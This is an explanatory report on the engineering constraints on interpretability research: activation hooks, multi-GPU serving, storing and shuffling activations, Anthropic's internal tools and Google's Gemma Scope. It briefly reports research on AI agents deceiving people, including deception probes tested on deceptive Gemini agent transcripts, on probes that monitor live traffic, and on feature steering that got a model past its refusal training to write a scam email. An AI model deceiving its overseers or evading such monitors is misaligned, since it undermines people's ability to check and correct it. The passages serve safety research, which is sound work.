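# Engineering infrastructure as a constraint on interpretability research at frontier scale

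## What interpretability research needs from a running model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of it now concerns large language models, which predict how a text continues. Developers design the training procedure for such a model, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the model's behaviour depends on. As a result, people know how a model was trained but not what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this gap as a safety problem because tests of behaviour alone can miss failures such as a model that deceives its testers.

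To study a model's internals, a researcher has to access values that exist only while the model runs, usually for just a moment. For a small model on one GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing), a few lines of code are enough. The largest models run on many GPUs at once, under software optimized for speed, where the same code may fail or produce more data than a laboratory can store.

### One token's path through a transformer

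Almost every large language model is a transformer, which handles text as tokens: words, or pieces of words. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token. The model begins by looking up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for "is". In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model whose parameters anyone can download, that vector has 3,584 numbers. It then passes through 42 layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

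$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors.)

Attn stands for attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, then compares the query of "is" with the keys of all the tokens up to and including it. The better a token's key matches, the more of its value goes into the vector that attention adds. This is how information about France can reach the position of "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It uses one matrix to turn the token's vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses another matrix to shorten the result to the original length. After the last layer,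 a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should have one of the highest scores.

The running vector for each token is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, and that does no processing itself. The paper studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure holds at any size. At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

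An activation is any vector that the model computes internally for a token at a given layer. Researchers usually collect activations at a few standard sites in each layer, such as the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. For Gemma 2 9B, these three sites give 126 vectors per token. In ordinary use, the software overwrites nearly all of them within a fraction of a second.

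### Reading, changing, taking gradients, opening the weights

Interpretability methods differ a great deal in their aims, but what they ask of a model comes down to four operations.

The most common need is to read activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains them. Researchers run labelled prompts through the model, save the activations at one middle layer and fit the classifier to them. The simplest version multiplies each token's activation by a learned vector, averages the results over the prompt and compares the average with a threshold. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed their input. The best ones roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at spotting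 requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs such probes on Gemini's live traffic.

Google can do this because it has access to Gemini's internals. *AgentDecept* (2026) instead used an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to test deception probes on transcripts of Gemini acting as an agent. It replayed the transcripts through GLM and read layer 27. The probe for falsification separated positive from negative cases well (an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect). But with the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. The approach has some value, but whatever the probe detected was GLM's representation of Gemini's text rather than Gemini's own internal state.

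A probe finds only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels: it is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features match a concept that a person can name. In symbols, with $x$ the activation,

$$x \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b, \qquad \text{with most entries of } f(x) \text{ equal to zero.}$$

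The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million directions for Gemma 2, using 4 to 16 billion tokens of text for each SAE. Running a model over that much text and saving its activations for later use is called activation harvesting.

A transcoder shares the sparse design of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes, not only what it represents. Training a transcoder requires recording both the MLP's inputs and its outputs.

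Neither tool faithfully reproduces what it replaces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment that inserted a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4. The model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This is a limit of the method, and better access or faster software would not obviously remove it.

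Reading also leaves open whether the model uses what the researcher found. A probe can detect a property that merely happens to be present. To test for causes, researchers change an activation during a run, which is called an intervention. Steering is the simplest kind: add a chosen vector to the activations and watch how the behaviour shifts. Among the results that Barez and colleagues survey is a single direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. Activation patching is more of a controlled experiment. Run "The capital of Italy is" and save an activation from it; then run the France prompt with that activation in place of the original, and see how far the score for "Paris" falls. The effect of a component $S$ is

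$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ measures the output and $\tilde h$ is the substitute activation. Each place tested costs another run. With 126 sites and five tokens, a complete sweep of this one short prompt would take 630 of them.

A gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in an internal value, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all internal values. Edge attribution patching multiplies these gradients by the difference between the activations in two runs. This estimates the effect of every connection between components with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas exact testing needs a forward pass for each connection. The estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, which is only roughly true in a nonlinear network. The backward pass also needs intermediate values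 from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them in memory or recompute them, when it would normally discard them.

Unlike the other methods, reading weights in its pure form doesn't require running the model. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one to get "virtual weights", which show how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. But the newer weight-based methods also run the model a great deal. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, then removed these pieces in many combinations to learn which ones the model needs for a given input. Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters; Gemma 2 9B is more than 130 times as large. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field concentrates on activations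 and pays little attention to how weights produce them.

### Hooks: the one-GPU case

Most researchers write and run models in PyTorch, a Python library that represents a network as nested modules: the model contains layers, and a layer contains an attention module and an MLP. A hook is code that a researcher attaches to one of these points and that runs whenever the computation reaches it. In simplified form:

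```
saved = []

def read(module, args, output):
    saved.append(copy(output))        # returns nothing: the run is unchanged

def steer(module, args, output):
    return output + 4 * direction     # the returned value replaces the output

handle = model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(read)
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

After these lines run, `saved` holds the residual stream at layer 20 for every token of the prompt. Replacing `read` with `steer` turns the same code into an intervention. PyTorch also has a matching hook for gradients, `register_full_backward_hook`, and a function that lists every weight by name. On one GPU, all four operations take minutes, and a student can try an idea in an afternoon.

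*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard PyTorch hook fires where a module begins or ends, so researchers can't capture a value that exists only partway through a module without rewriting the model code. PyTorch also has a hook that attaches to every module at once, but its documentation, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, warns that it is "only intended for debugging/profiling purposes".

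### Why large models run on many GPUs

NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM*, a guide to the company's software for running models, gives two reasons for using several GPUs: the model does not fit in one GPU's memory, or one GPU is too slow. Big models need several GPUs for memory alone. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes.

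Engineers have four main ways of dividing the work, and each affects where a researcher will find a given activation.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of the weight matrices, computes its share and exchanges partial results with the others, so a hook inside an MLP may receive only a slice of the vector. Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to each GPU and passes activations from one GPU to the next, so layer 20 and layer 60 may be on different machines. It requires less communication than tensor parallelism, according to vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used open-source program for running large models.

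Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so each such layer sends the tokens of a single sentence to different GPUs and then gathers the results. Data parallelism copies the model and gives each copy its own requests. This is easy for an ordinary model, but in a mixture-of-experts model the copies often share their expert layers and have to synchronise at every forward pass, as vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* explains. Operators also mix these schemes within one model, for example by copying the attention layers while splitting the experts across GPUs.

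### Inference engines, prefill and decode

Serving many users efficiently takes an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, as well as a way to divide the work among chips. Simple model code works on a batch of prompts until the longest answer is complete, which leaves much of the hardware idle. An engine keeps the GPUs busy by starting new requests as old ones finish. It also manages memory and swaps the plain PyTorch operations for faster ones, some of which merge several steps into one. Engines replaced simple code for large models because of this speed, which comes partly from removing the places where a hook would attach.

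Engines process a request in two phases. Prefill processes all the tokens of the given text in parallel. Decode then generates new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the engine stores them in the KV cache, which takes up GPU memory that a researcher might want to use for saving other data.

The phase that matters depends on the research. Collecting activations from existing text needs only prefill, which produces the vectors for a whole document together. Steering a conversation or monitoring an answer for signs of deception during generation requires work at every decode step. Each step processes one token per request, so any delay repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

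### How much data activations make

The size of a harvest follows from a short formula:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{sites per layer} \times \text{vector width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

For one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with 8 billion tokens and four bytes per number, this gives

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

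or about 100 TiB (a tebibyte, TiB, is slightly more than a trillion bytes), which agrees with the figure that Lieberum and colleagues report. The text itself, at four bytes per token, would fit in 32 gigabytes. Taking all 42 layers and three sites in each, and treating the sites as equally wide, multiplies the total by 126, to around 13,000 TiB. Two-byte numbers would halve it. A laboratory can also discard activations and recompute them when it needs them, but then it pays in GPU time for what it saves in disks.

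Most probes need much less storage. The activations from one site for ten thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each take up about 143 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. But Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on very long prompts raised costs more than tenfold, because moving the activations through memory became the bottleneck.

Training an SAE on the harvested activations also takes computing time. An SAE with 131,072 features on a vector of 3,584 numbers has about 940 million parameters, more than four times as many as the Gemma 2 9B layer it describes, which has a little under 200 million. A full study needs a separate SAE for every site.

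Four constraints therefore limit interpretability research at frontier scale. Access determines which operations, if any, a researcher may perform on a model's internals. Instrumentation is the difficulty of making a hook work inside a fast engine spread over many GPUs. Storage limits how much of the hook's output researchers can keep, and compute limits how many runs and backward passes a project can perform and how many dictionaries it can train. These constraints affect some methods more than others. Probing a closed model takes little disk space but is impossible without the developer's cooperation. A team that wants to train a complete set of SAEs on an open model has the access it needs but may run out of disk space or GPU time.

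## Anthropic's internal tools for studying its own models

Anthropic has a team that studies the internals of its Claude models. The team can access weights and activations that nobody outside the company can, so it largely avoids the lack of access that stops most researchers. The team's writing about its tools since 2021 shows which difficulties remain.

### Garçon: sending the hook to the model

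In 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to read activations in any layer of the company's largest models, and to switch off single components and watch the effect. Researchers often do this by attaching hooks from a notebook (a document in which they run code piece by piece), but a hook runs inside the program that holds its layer. Once a model needs several computers, most of its layers are in programs that the notebook can't reach. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool, also called Garçon, that the team built to get around this.

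Garçon leaves the model on the cluster and brings the researcher's code to it. The researcher starts a server by pointing to a saved model, and Garçon detects the configuration and the number of GPUs. The notebook then connects to the server, where the model has a set of named points for attaching hooks. (Elhage and colleagues call the attached functions "probes", but they have nothing to do with the classifiers of that name.) In simplified form, with invented names, an experiment looks like this:

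```
model = connect("big-model")               # the model runs on a cluster

def keep_top_ten(store, activation):       # this function runs there too
    store.best = merge(store.best, activation, keep=10)

for batch in text:
    model.forward(batch, hooks={"layers.40.mlp": keep_top_ten})
```

On the server, each GPU has its own process. One process receives the request and passes it to the others, and they all run the model in step. Garçon collects the data saved by each hook from the machine that holds the hooked layer. Hooks can also change activations, as in PyTorch. Garçon can run backward passes and look up weights by name too, and a researcher can do all of this from one notebook.

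Running the function next to the model greatly reduces network traffic. Suppose a researcher wants the ten tokens that most strongly activate each of 10,000 neurons in one MLP layer, over a million passages of 1,000 tokens. Sending every activation back to the notebook, at two bytes each, would move 20 terabytes, while the running top-ten lists take up about a megabyte. Elhage and colleagues collected examples for neurons this way, and judged that returning the full activations would be orders of magnitude slower. For the same reason, Garçon saves only what a hook specifies.

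The team came to use Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic used it to inspect their models informally. Researchers also used it for small models, because loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU takes a while, and a server that is already running lets them make a first plot much sooner. Servers started from a notebook shut down after an hour of inactivity, so researchers don't have to remember to free the GPUs.

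All this took around 1,000 lines of code, but the code relies heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running models across machines. Elhage and colleagues described the two as closely tied, so a laboratory without similar software might need more than a few weeks to do the same.

Garçon also runs any Python code that a user sends it. That is reasonable among colleagues, but a service open to the public would need a different design.

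Anthropic could thus place a hook almost anywhere in a large model by the end of 2021. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", which the team released the same day, did not require this capability because it covered only toy models. Nearly two years later, the team's first major study with sparse autoencoders used a one-layer model. In both cases, the team lacked a method for interpreting what the hooks returned.

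### Shuffling 100 terabytes

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a single-layer transformer with only 512 neurons in its MLP. They ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each passage. This gave them 10 billion vectors, and they used just over 8 billion of these in a million training steps of 8,192 vectors each. More data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

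The activation vectors have to be in random order. Training adjusts an SAE's dictionary after every batch, and the model produces the vectors in the order of the text. Without shuffling, a batch of 8,192 vectors would come from about 33 passages, and each adjustment would fit the dictionary to the topics of those passages. Bricken and colleagues mixed the vectors so that each batch drew on many different passages.

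Shuffling is trivial while the data fit in memory. Anthropic's 2024 blog post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how the team shuffled a dataset that no longer fit. The team first chose a method that was quick to implement, in which they generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among many jobs. Each job read all the data, picked out the vectors in its share, and wrote them in the right order. This took hours at first, and days once the dataset reached 100 terabytes.

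Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs it used, but if each job could hold 100 gigabytes in memory, 100 terabytes would need 1,000 jobs. Each job would read all 100 terabytes, so together they would read 100 petabytes.

The replacement works in several passes, and never has a job read data that it will not use. With the same memory, and 100 output files per job, it goes like this:

1. Each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 gigabytes, shuffles them in memory and deals them out into 100 files of one gigabyte. File 1 from every job, taken together, makes a one-terabyte pile that will become the first hundredth of the final order. File 2 from every job makes the next pile, and so on.
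2. Ten jobs do the same within each pile. This leaves 10,000 piles of 10 gigabytes.
3. Each pile now fits in memory, so a job loads it, shuffles it and writes it out.

Every vector crosses the network three times instead of a thousand. In general, for a dataset of size $D$ and a memory of size $M$ per job, the amounts read are

$$\text{read everything: } \frac{D}{M}\times D, \qquad \text{multi-pass: } \left(1+\left\lceil \log_{100}\frac{D}{M}\right\rceil\right)\times D.$$

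To shuffle 100 terabytes, the older method reads 100 petabytes and the multi-pass shuffle reads 300 terabytes. The multi-pass shuffle also writes 300 terabytes, compared with 100 for the older method, but this increase is small relative to the reduction in reading. Assuming the storage system delivers 100 gigabytes per second in total, the reading would take eleven and a half days with the older method and 50 minutes with the multi-pass shuffle. A fourth pass would raise the limit on dataset size from one petabyte to 100 petabytes.

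Anthropic describes the 100 terabytes as 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, and dates them to the work on *Towards Monosemanticity*. A kilobyte is right for 512 numbers at two bytes each, but 100 billion data points is ten times the dataset the paper describes and about twelve times what was used for training. Perhaps the team had collected more for other experiments, or the figure could be a mix-up with the 100 billion tokens of text used to train the transformer itself. The difference matters because the amount of reading the old method requires grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 10 terabytes would have meant reading one petabyte, a hundredth of what 100 terabytes would require.

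### Finding examples for millions of features

The directions a trained SAE learns, called features, have no labels. To work out what a feature responds to, a researcher looks at text that activates it. The strongest examples alone can mislead, since a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may also respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. So Anthropic's pipeline collects a random sample of each feature's activations as well as the strongest ones.

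It does this over 100 million tokens. The largest dictionary the team had trained by then had 34 million features, which gives 3.4 quadrillion token-feature pairs. Storing a two-byte number for each pair would take almost seven petabytes, and nearly all of the numbers would be zero.

The pipeline never stores that table. It starts from activations the team has already saved, so the language model doesn't have to run again. Each job takes one slice of the text and one slice of the features. For every feature in its slice, it keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and ten times as many random tokens on which the feature is active. A second round of jobs, split by feature alone, merges these partial lists into one list per feature.

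A lone token is hard to interpret, so the display also shows how strongly the feature responds to the words around it. At first, each job took a group of features and fetched the activations surrounding their examples. But those examples are scattered across the dataset, and there was no easy way to read only the parts a job needed. The team added a pass that goes through the text in order and copies the activations each group of features will need into a separate file, which a job can then read from start to finish. The multi-pass shuffle works on the same principle, since an extra sequential pass over the data is much faster than scattered reads.

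### *Scaling Monosemanticity* as an engineering project

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found features for abstract and safety-relevant concepts, such as deception and security flaws in code, and could change the model's behaviour by amplifying features. For example, amplifying a feature for scam emails could get Sonnet to write a scam email despite its training to refuse.

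An SAE of that size is itself a large model. Templeton and colleagues don't disclose the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but if it were only as wide as Gemma 2 9B's, the largest SAE would have 240 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as Gemma itself, and would fill 480 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. No single GPU of the time could hold it, so the team had to apply tensor parallelism to the SAE as well as to the model under study.

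The paper's account of who did what covers infrastructure before results. Team members built a system to manage chains of dependent cluster jobs, expanded the collection of activations, wrote the scalable shuffle and sped up data loading during training. They regularly repeated a standard set of training runs to catch changes that had accidentally made things worse. Others extended the tools for recording and injecting activations, and built an interface for steering.

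Templeton and colleagues studied only one site, the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose it partly because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train. Larger SAEs also brought diminishing returns. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live features out of 34 million.

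Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They called this untenable and asked for more efficient algorithms. They also had no ground truth for judging a dictionary, only a training objective that seemed to correlate with interpretable features. Better data pipelines would let the team run more experiments on both problems, but wouldn't solve either.

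### The case for hiring engineers

In a 2024 post, Anthropic argued that engineering would be "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress in interpretability, and therefore in AI safety. The interpretability team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. The post was written to recruit engineers, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to stress how much it needed them.

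The shuffle is still decent evidence that infrastructure constrained the research, because researchers waited days for a step that should have taken far less time. But Anthropic also says that the problem was neither new nor cutting-edge, and that the team found the basis of its solution in someone else's blog post. This supports a narrower claim, that the team had too few people to fix known problems promptly. Anthropic also did not invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until experiments suggested that the idea worked, so the engineering shortage followed from a scientific result. Whether the argument holds for the field as a whole depends on whether it holds for groups with much less access and money.

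Anthropic has since repeated the claim in stronger terms in a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, which says that engineering and infrastructure are already a bottleneck. It adds that the team's methods are now used in safety audits of frontier models, which have deadlines. According to Workway's copy of the advertisement, the team runs its own customized inference stack, with services that let researchers edit activations in the middle of a forward pass. The advertisement also compares training dictionaries to pretraining language models, with jobs "across thousands of chips", though the wording doesn't make clear whether the team's own jobs get that large.

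Even inside Anthropic, access to models has become an engineering problem. In another 2026 job advertisement, the company sought an early member for a new infrastructure effort within the interpretability team. The effort aims to give researchers deep access to frontier models that is secure and private by default, without slowing them down. Garçon ran whatever code a colleague sent, and a tool like that is harder to justify when the model is among the company's most valuable assets.

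### What the later papers disclose

Anthropic's papers from 2025 and 2026 usually name the models they study. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. By 2026 the team was working on the company's strongest models before their release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studied Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and included a result from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview.

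Their method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another, cut off at the layer the activation comes from, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no hardware figures for the Claude models, but they report that the main stage of training for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Using the method also takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need five million, and they consider much longer transcripts impractical.

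Other recent work at Anthropic needs much less data. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates how an activation at a given layer tends to affect the words the model will produce. The main experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1,000 prompts are enough to compute the lens, which avoids the need to shuffle petabytes of data. However, computing the lens requires gradients. The most direct method takes one backward pass per prompt for every number in the residual stream, or 3.6 million passes for 1,000 prompts on a model as wide as Gemma 2 9B. A team with the weights can manage this, but an ordinary API returns only text, so outside researchers cannot compute the lens through one.

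Staff numbers are harder to find. An advertisement for managers, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, describes the team as fast-growing but gives no figure, and neither does Anthropic's team page. Author lists are not a reliable guide to the team's size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, although the team had 18 members at the time. The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has 20 authors, who thank another 16 people at Anthropic for help with infrastructure alone.

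Google DeepMind's publications show a similar split between open and closed models. Lieberum and colleagues report token counts, dictionary sizes and storage for Gemma 2, while Kramár and colleagues give the cost of a Gemini probe only as a fraction of the cost of running the model. The published result on inserting an SAE into OpenAI's GPT-4 is also relative and doesn't reveal how much compute went into the model.

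Outsiders can test the methods on other models. Neel Nanda, working outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on an open one-layer model and found that the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* seemed to hold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with trained versions for open models. Claims about Claude itself are harder to test because outsiders cannot run new text through Sonnet to see whether a feature responds as described. Templeton and colleagues also withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some of their plots, for safety and competitive reasons, and a 2026 version of the paper still omits the size. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out what the project cost or how the cost would grow for a larger model.

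Researchers outside Anthropic sometimes cannot even reproduce the behaviour they want to study. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 answered 42. The effect depended on particular sampling settings, and they report that it does not seem to be reproducible through the public API.

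## Gemma Scope: storing petabytes of activations

Google DeepMind has twice trained SAEs for Google's open models and released them for free. The first set, Gemma Scope, came out in July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity (how many features are active on a typical token). The team wanted to help researchers outside industry, few of whom could afford to train a full set. The project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations (1 PiB is 1,024 TiB, or about 1.13 petabytes).

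The second release followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as in 2024, and training over a trillion parameters. Every layer of the 27B model now has SAEs. The release also adds transcoders for every layer of every model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest.

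Gemma Scope 2 has separate SAEs for the chat versions of the models. The team made these by further training the base models' SAEs on the chat models' answers to public collections of user prompts (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Earlier results from Lieberum and colleagues (2024) suggested that this would work. When they inserted base-model SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, its predictions were only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

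### From the model to the disk

McDougall and colleagues largely kept the 2024 training method, including the shuffle, so the first paper is still the best guide to how DeepMind handles the data.

Lieberum and colleagues ran each model over text similar to its training data, shuffled the activations and wrote them to hard drives, using four bytes per number. Activations for 8 billion tokens from all sites of the 2B and 9B models took up about 17 PiB, roughly 70% of it from the 9B model. The rest of the 20 PiB came from the 27B model, some runs on 16 billion tokens, and a reserve of extra tokens. The team split the data into files (shards) of 10 to 20 GiB each, so there must have been around a million files.

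DeepMind's shuffle was much simpler than Anthropic's. It mixed activations only within buckets of about a million. A million vectors from Gemma 2 9B take up 14 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. If the texts were about 1,000 tokens long, each bucket held about a thousand texts, and a training batch of 4,096 vectors would include vectors from nearly all of them. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but they did not check this systematically. If they are right, Anthropic's team could have avoided much of its trouble with shuffling by accepting a less random order.

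### Reading it back

Reading the data fast enough was also a problem. An SAE is a very shallow network, so each training step is short, and every token arrives as thousands of numbers. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 features got through a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds. For Gemma 2 9B, the disks therefore had to deliver

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes}}{0.045 \text{ s}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes per second},$$

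which fits the paper's figure of more than 1 GiB per second for a single SAE. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. With slower disks, the chips would spend part of that time waiting.

DeepMind also trained about five versions of each SAE at different sparsities, all on the same activations. Five jobs reading separately would have needed over 5 GiB per second, so the team put servers between the disks and the training jobs:

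1. Each server reads one continuous slice of the data for a given site and layer, and keeps a number of batches in memory.
2. Several training jobs request batches from the same servers, so one disk read serves all of them.
3. The server keeps loading new batches in place of the oldest ones.
4. Each job records which batches it has processed. If it falls behind, for example after a crash, the servers can go through the data again and supply what it missed.

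Jobs that run at different speeds may therefore read different data, or the same data in a different order. This makes comparisons between SAEs slightly less clean, but Lieberum and colleagues considered the saving well worth it.

### Storing or recomputing

The alternative is to store nothing and rerun the model whenever someone wants to train an SAE. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

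Let $R$ be the cost of running the model over the text once, and $s$ the cost of storing the activations for a day. If a team trains SAEs in $n$ separate rounds over $T$ days, the activations cost

$$\text{storing: } R + sT, \qquad \text{recomputing: } nR.$$

By DeepMind's figures, $sT$ is at most a tenth of $R$, so storing is cheaper from the second round on. DeepMind expected many rounds because it wanted to vary the sparsity separately from other settings and to retrain SAEs at will.

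A team that knows all its settings in advance can run the model once and train every SAE on the activations as they are generated, so storing them would only add expense. Lieberum and colleagues also say that a hard limit on disk space, or a lack of fast disks, would be a reason to recompute activations rather than store them.

Gemma Scope predicts that its comparison between storing and recomputing activations will hold in general, but it doesn't give the prices behind it, and a laboratory that rents its equipment might get a different answer. Running 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or around 100 hours on one H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. If the GPU costs \$3 an hour and cloud storage costs \$20 per terabyte per month, one run costs about \$300, while keeping the 100 TiB from a single site costs about \$2,200 a month. At those prices,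 storing is worthwhile only if a team would otherwise rerun the model more than seven times a month. Google has its own disks, and in 2024 it used older chips and 32-bit numbers, which make running the model more expensive relative to storage.

Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs also released in 2024, recomputed activations during training instead of storing them. It covers every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, so storing the activations from one site would take 4,096 times as much space as storing the text at equal precision.

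This kind of training uses a buffer in memory. The model processes text to fill the buffer with activations, the program shuffles them, and the SAE trains on batches drawn from the buffer. As the buffer runs low, the model processes more text to refill it. The shuffle is only partial, because two activations can end up in the same batch only if they are in the buffer at the same time. A bigger buffer mixes the data better but uses more memory.

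### Storing less and reusing it

More recent work suggests that DeepMind may have stored far more activations than it needed. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of distinct activations, repeating smaller sets more often. SAE quality, measured by explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces), rose steeply as small sets grew and then levelled off.

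The table gives the smallest set of vectors tested that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance, for SAEs trained on 1.28 billion vectors in total. Storing a fresh vector for every training example would take 9.54 TiB at two bytes per number.

| Features in the dictionary | Different activations needed | Storage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64× |
| 32k | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32× |
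| 64k | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16× |
| 128k | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8× |

If 160 million vectors were also enough for Gemma Scope's SAEs with 131,072 features, each site of Gemma 2 9B would need about 2 TiB instead of 100. But that is a big extrapolation, because the number of vectors needed for the largest dictionary doubled when the training budget went from 640 million to 1.28 billion, and Gemma Scope used 8 billion.

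Rare features are a more serious concern. If a feature appears once in 10 million tokens, the full 1.28 billion tokens would contain about 128 different examples of it. A set of 20 million would contain about two, and the SAE would train on each of them 64 times. The small set would also have a 13% chance of containing none at all. Explained variance would hardly change if the SAE missed such a feature, but a safety researcher might be looking for that kind of feature. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that repetition cannot introduce a feature that the stored data lack. In their other tests, scores for how well a language model could explain the features stayed high. But they trained each SAE in the main experiment only once, so it's hard to tell how much the results vary by chance.

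A team could also compress the activations it stores, as CLT-Forge, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, does.

### What a download replaces

A trained SAE is far smaller than the data used to train it. For Gemma 2 9B, the half of a 131,072-feature SAE that turns activations into features takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of the activations from one site. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) ran that half together with the model on one 48-gigabyte GPU. People without a GPU can view many of the features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows a short explanation of each feature and texts on which it is active.

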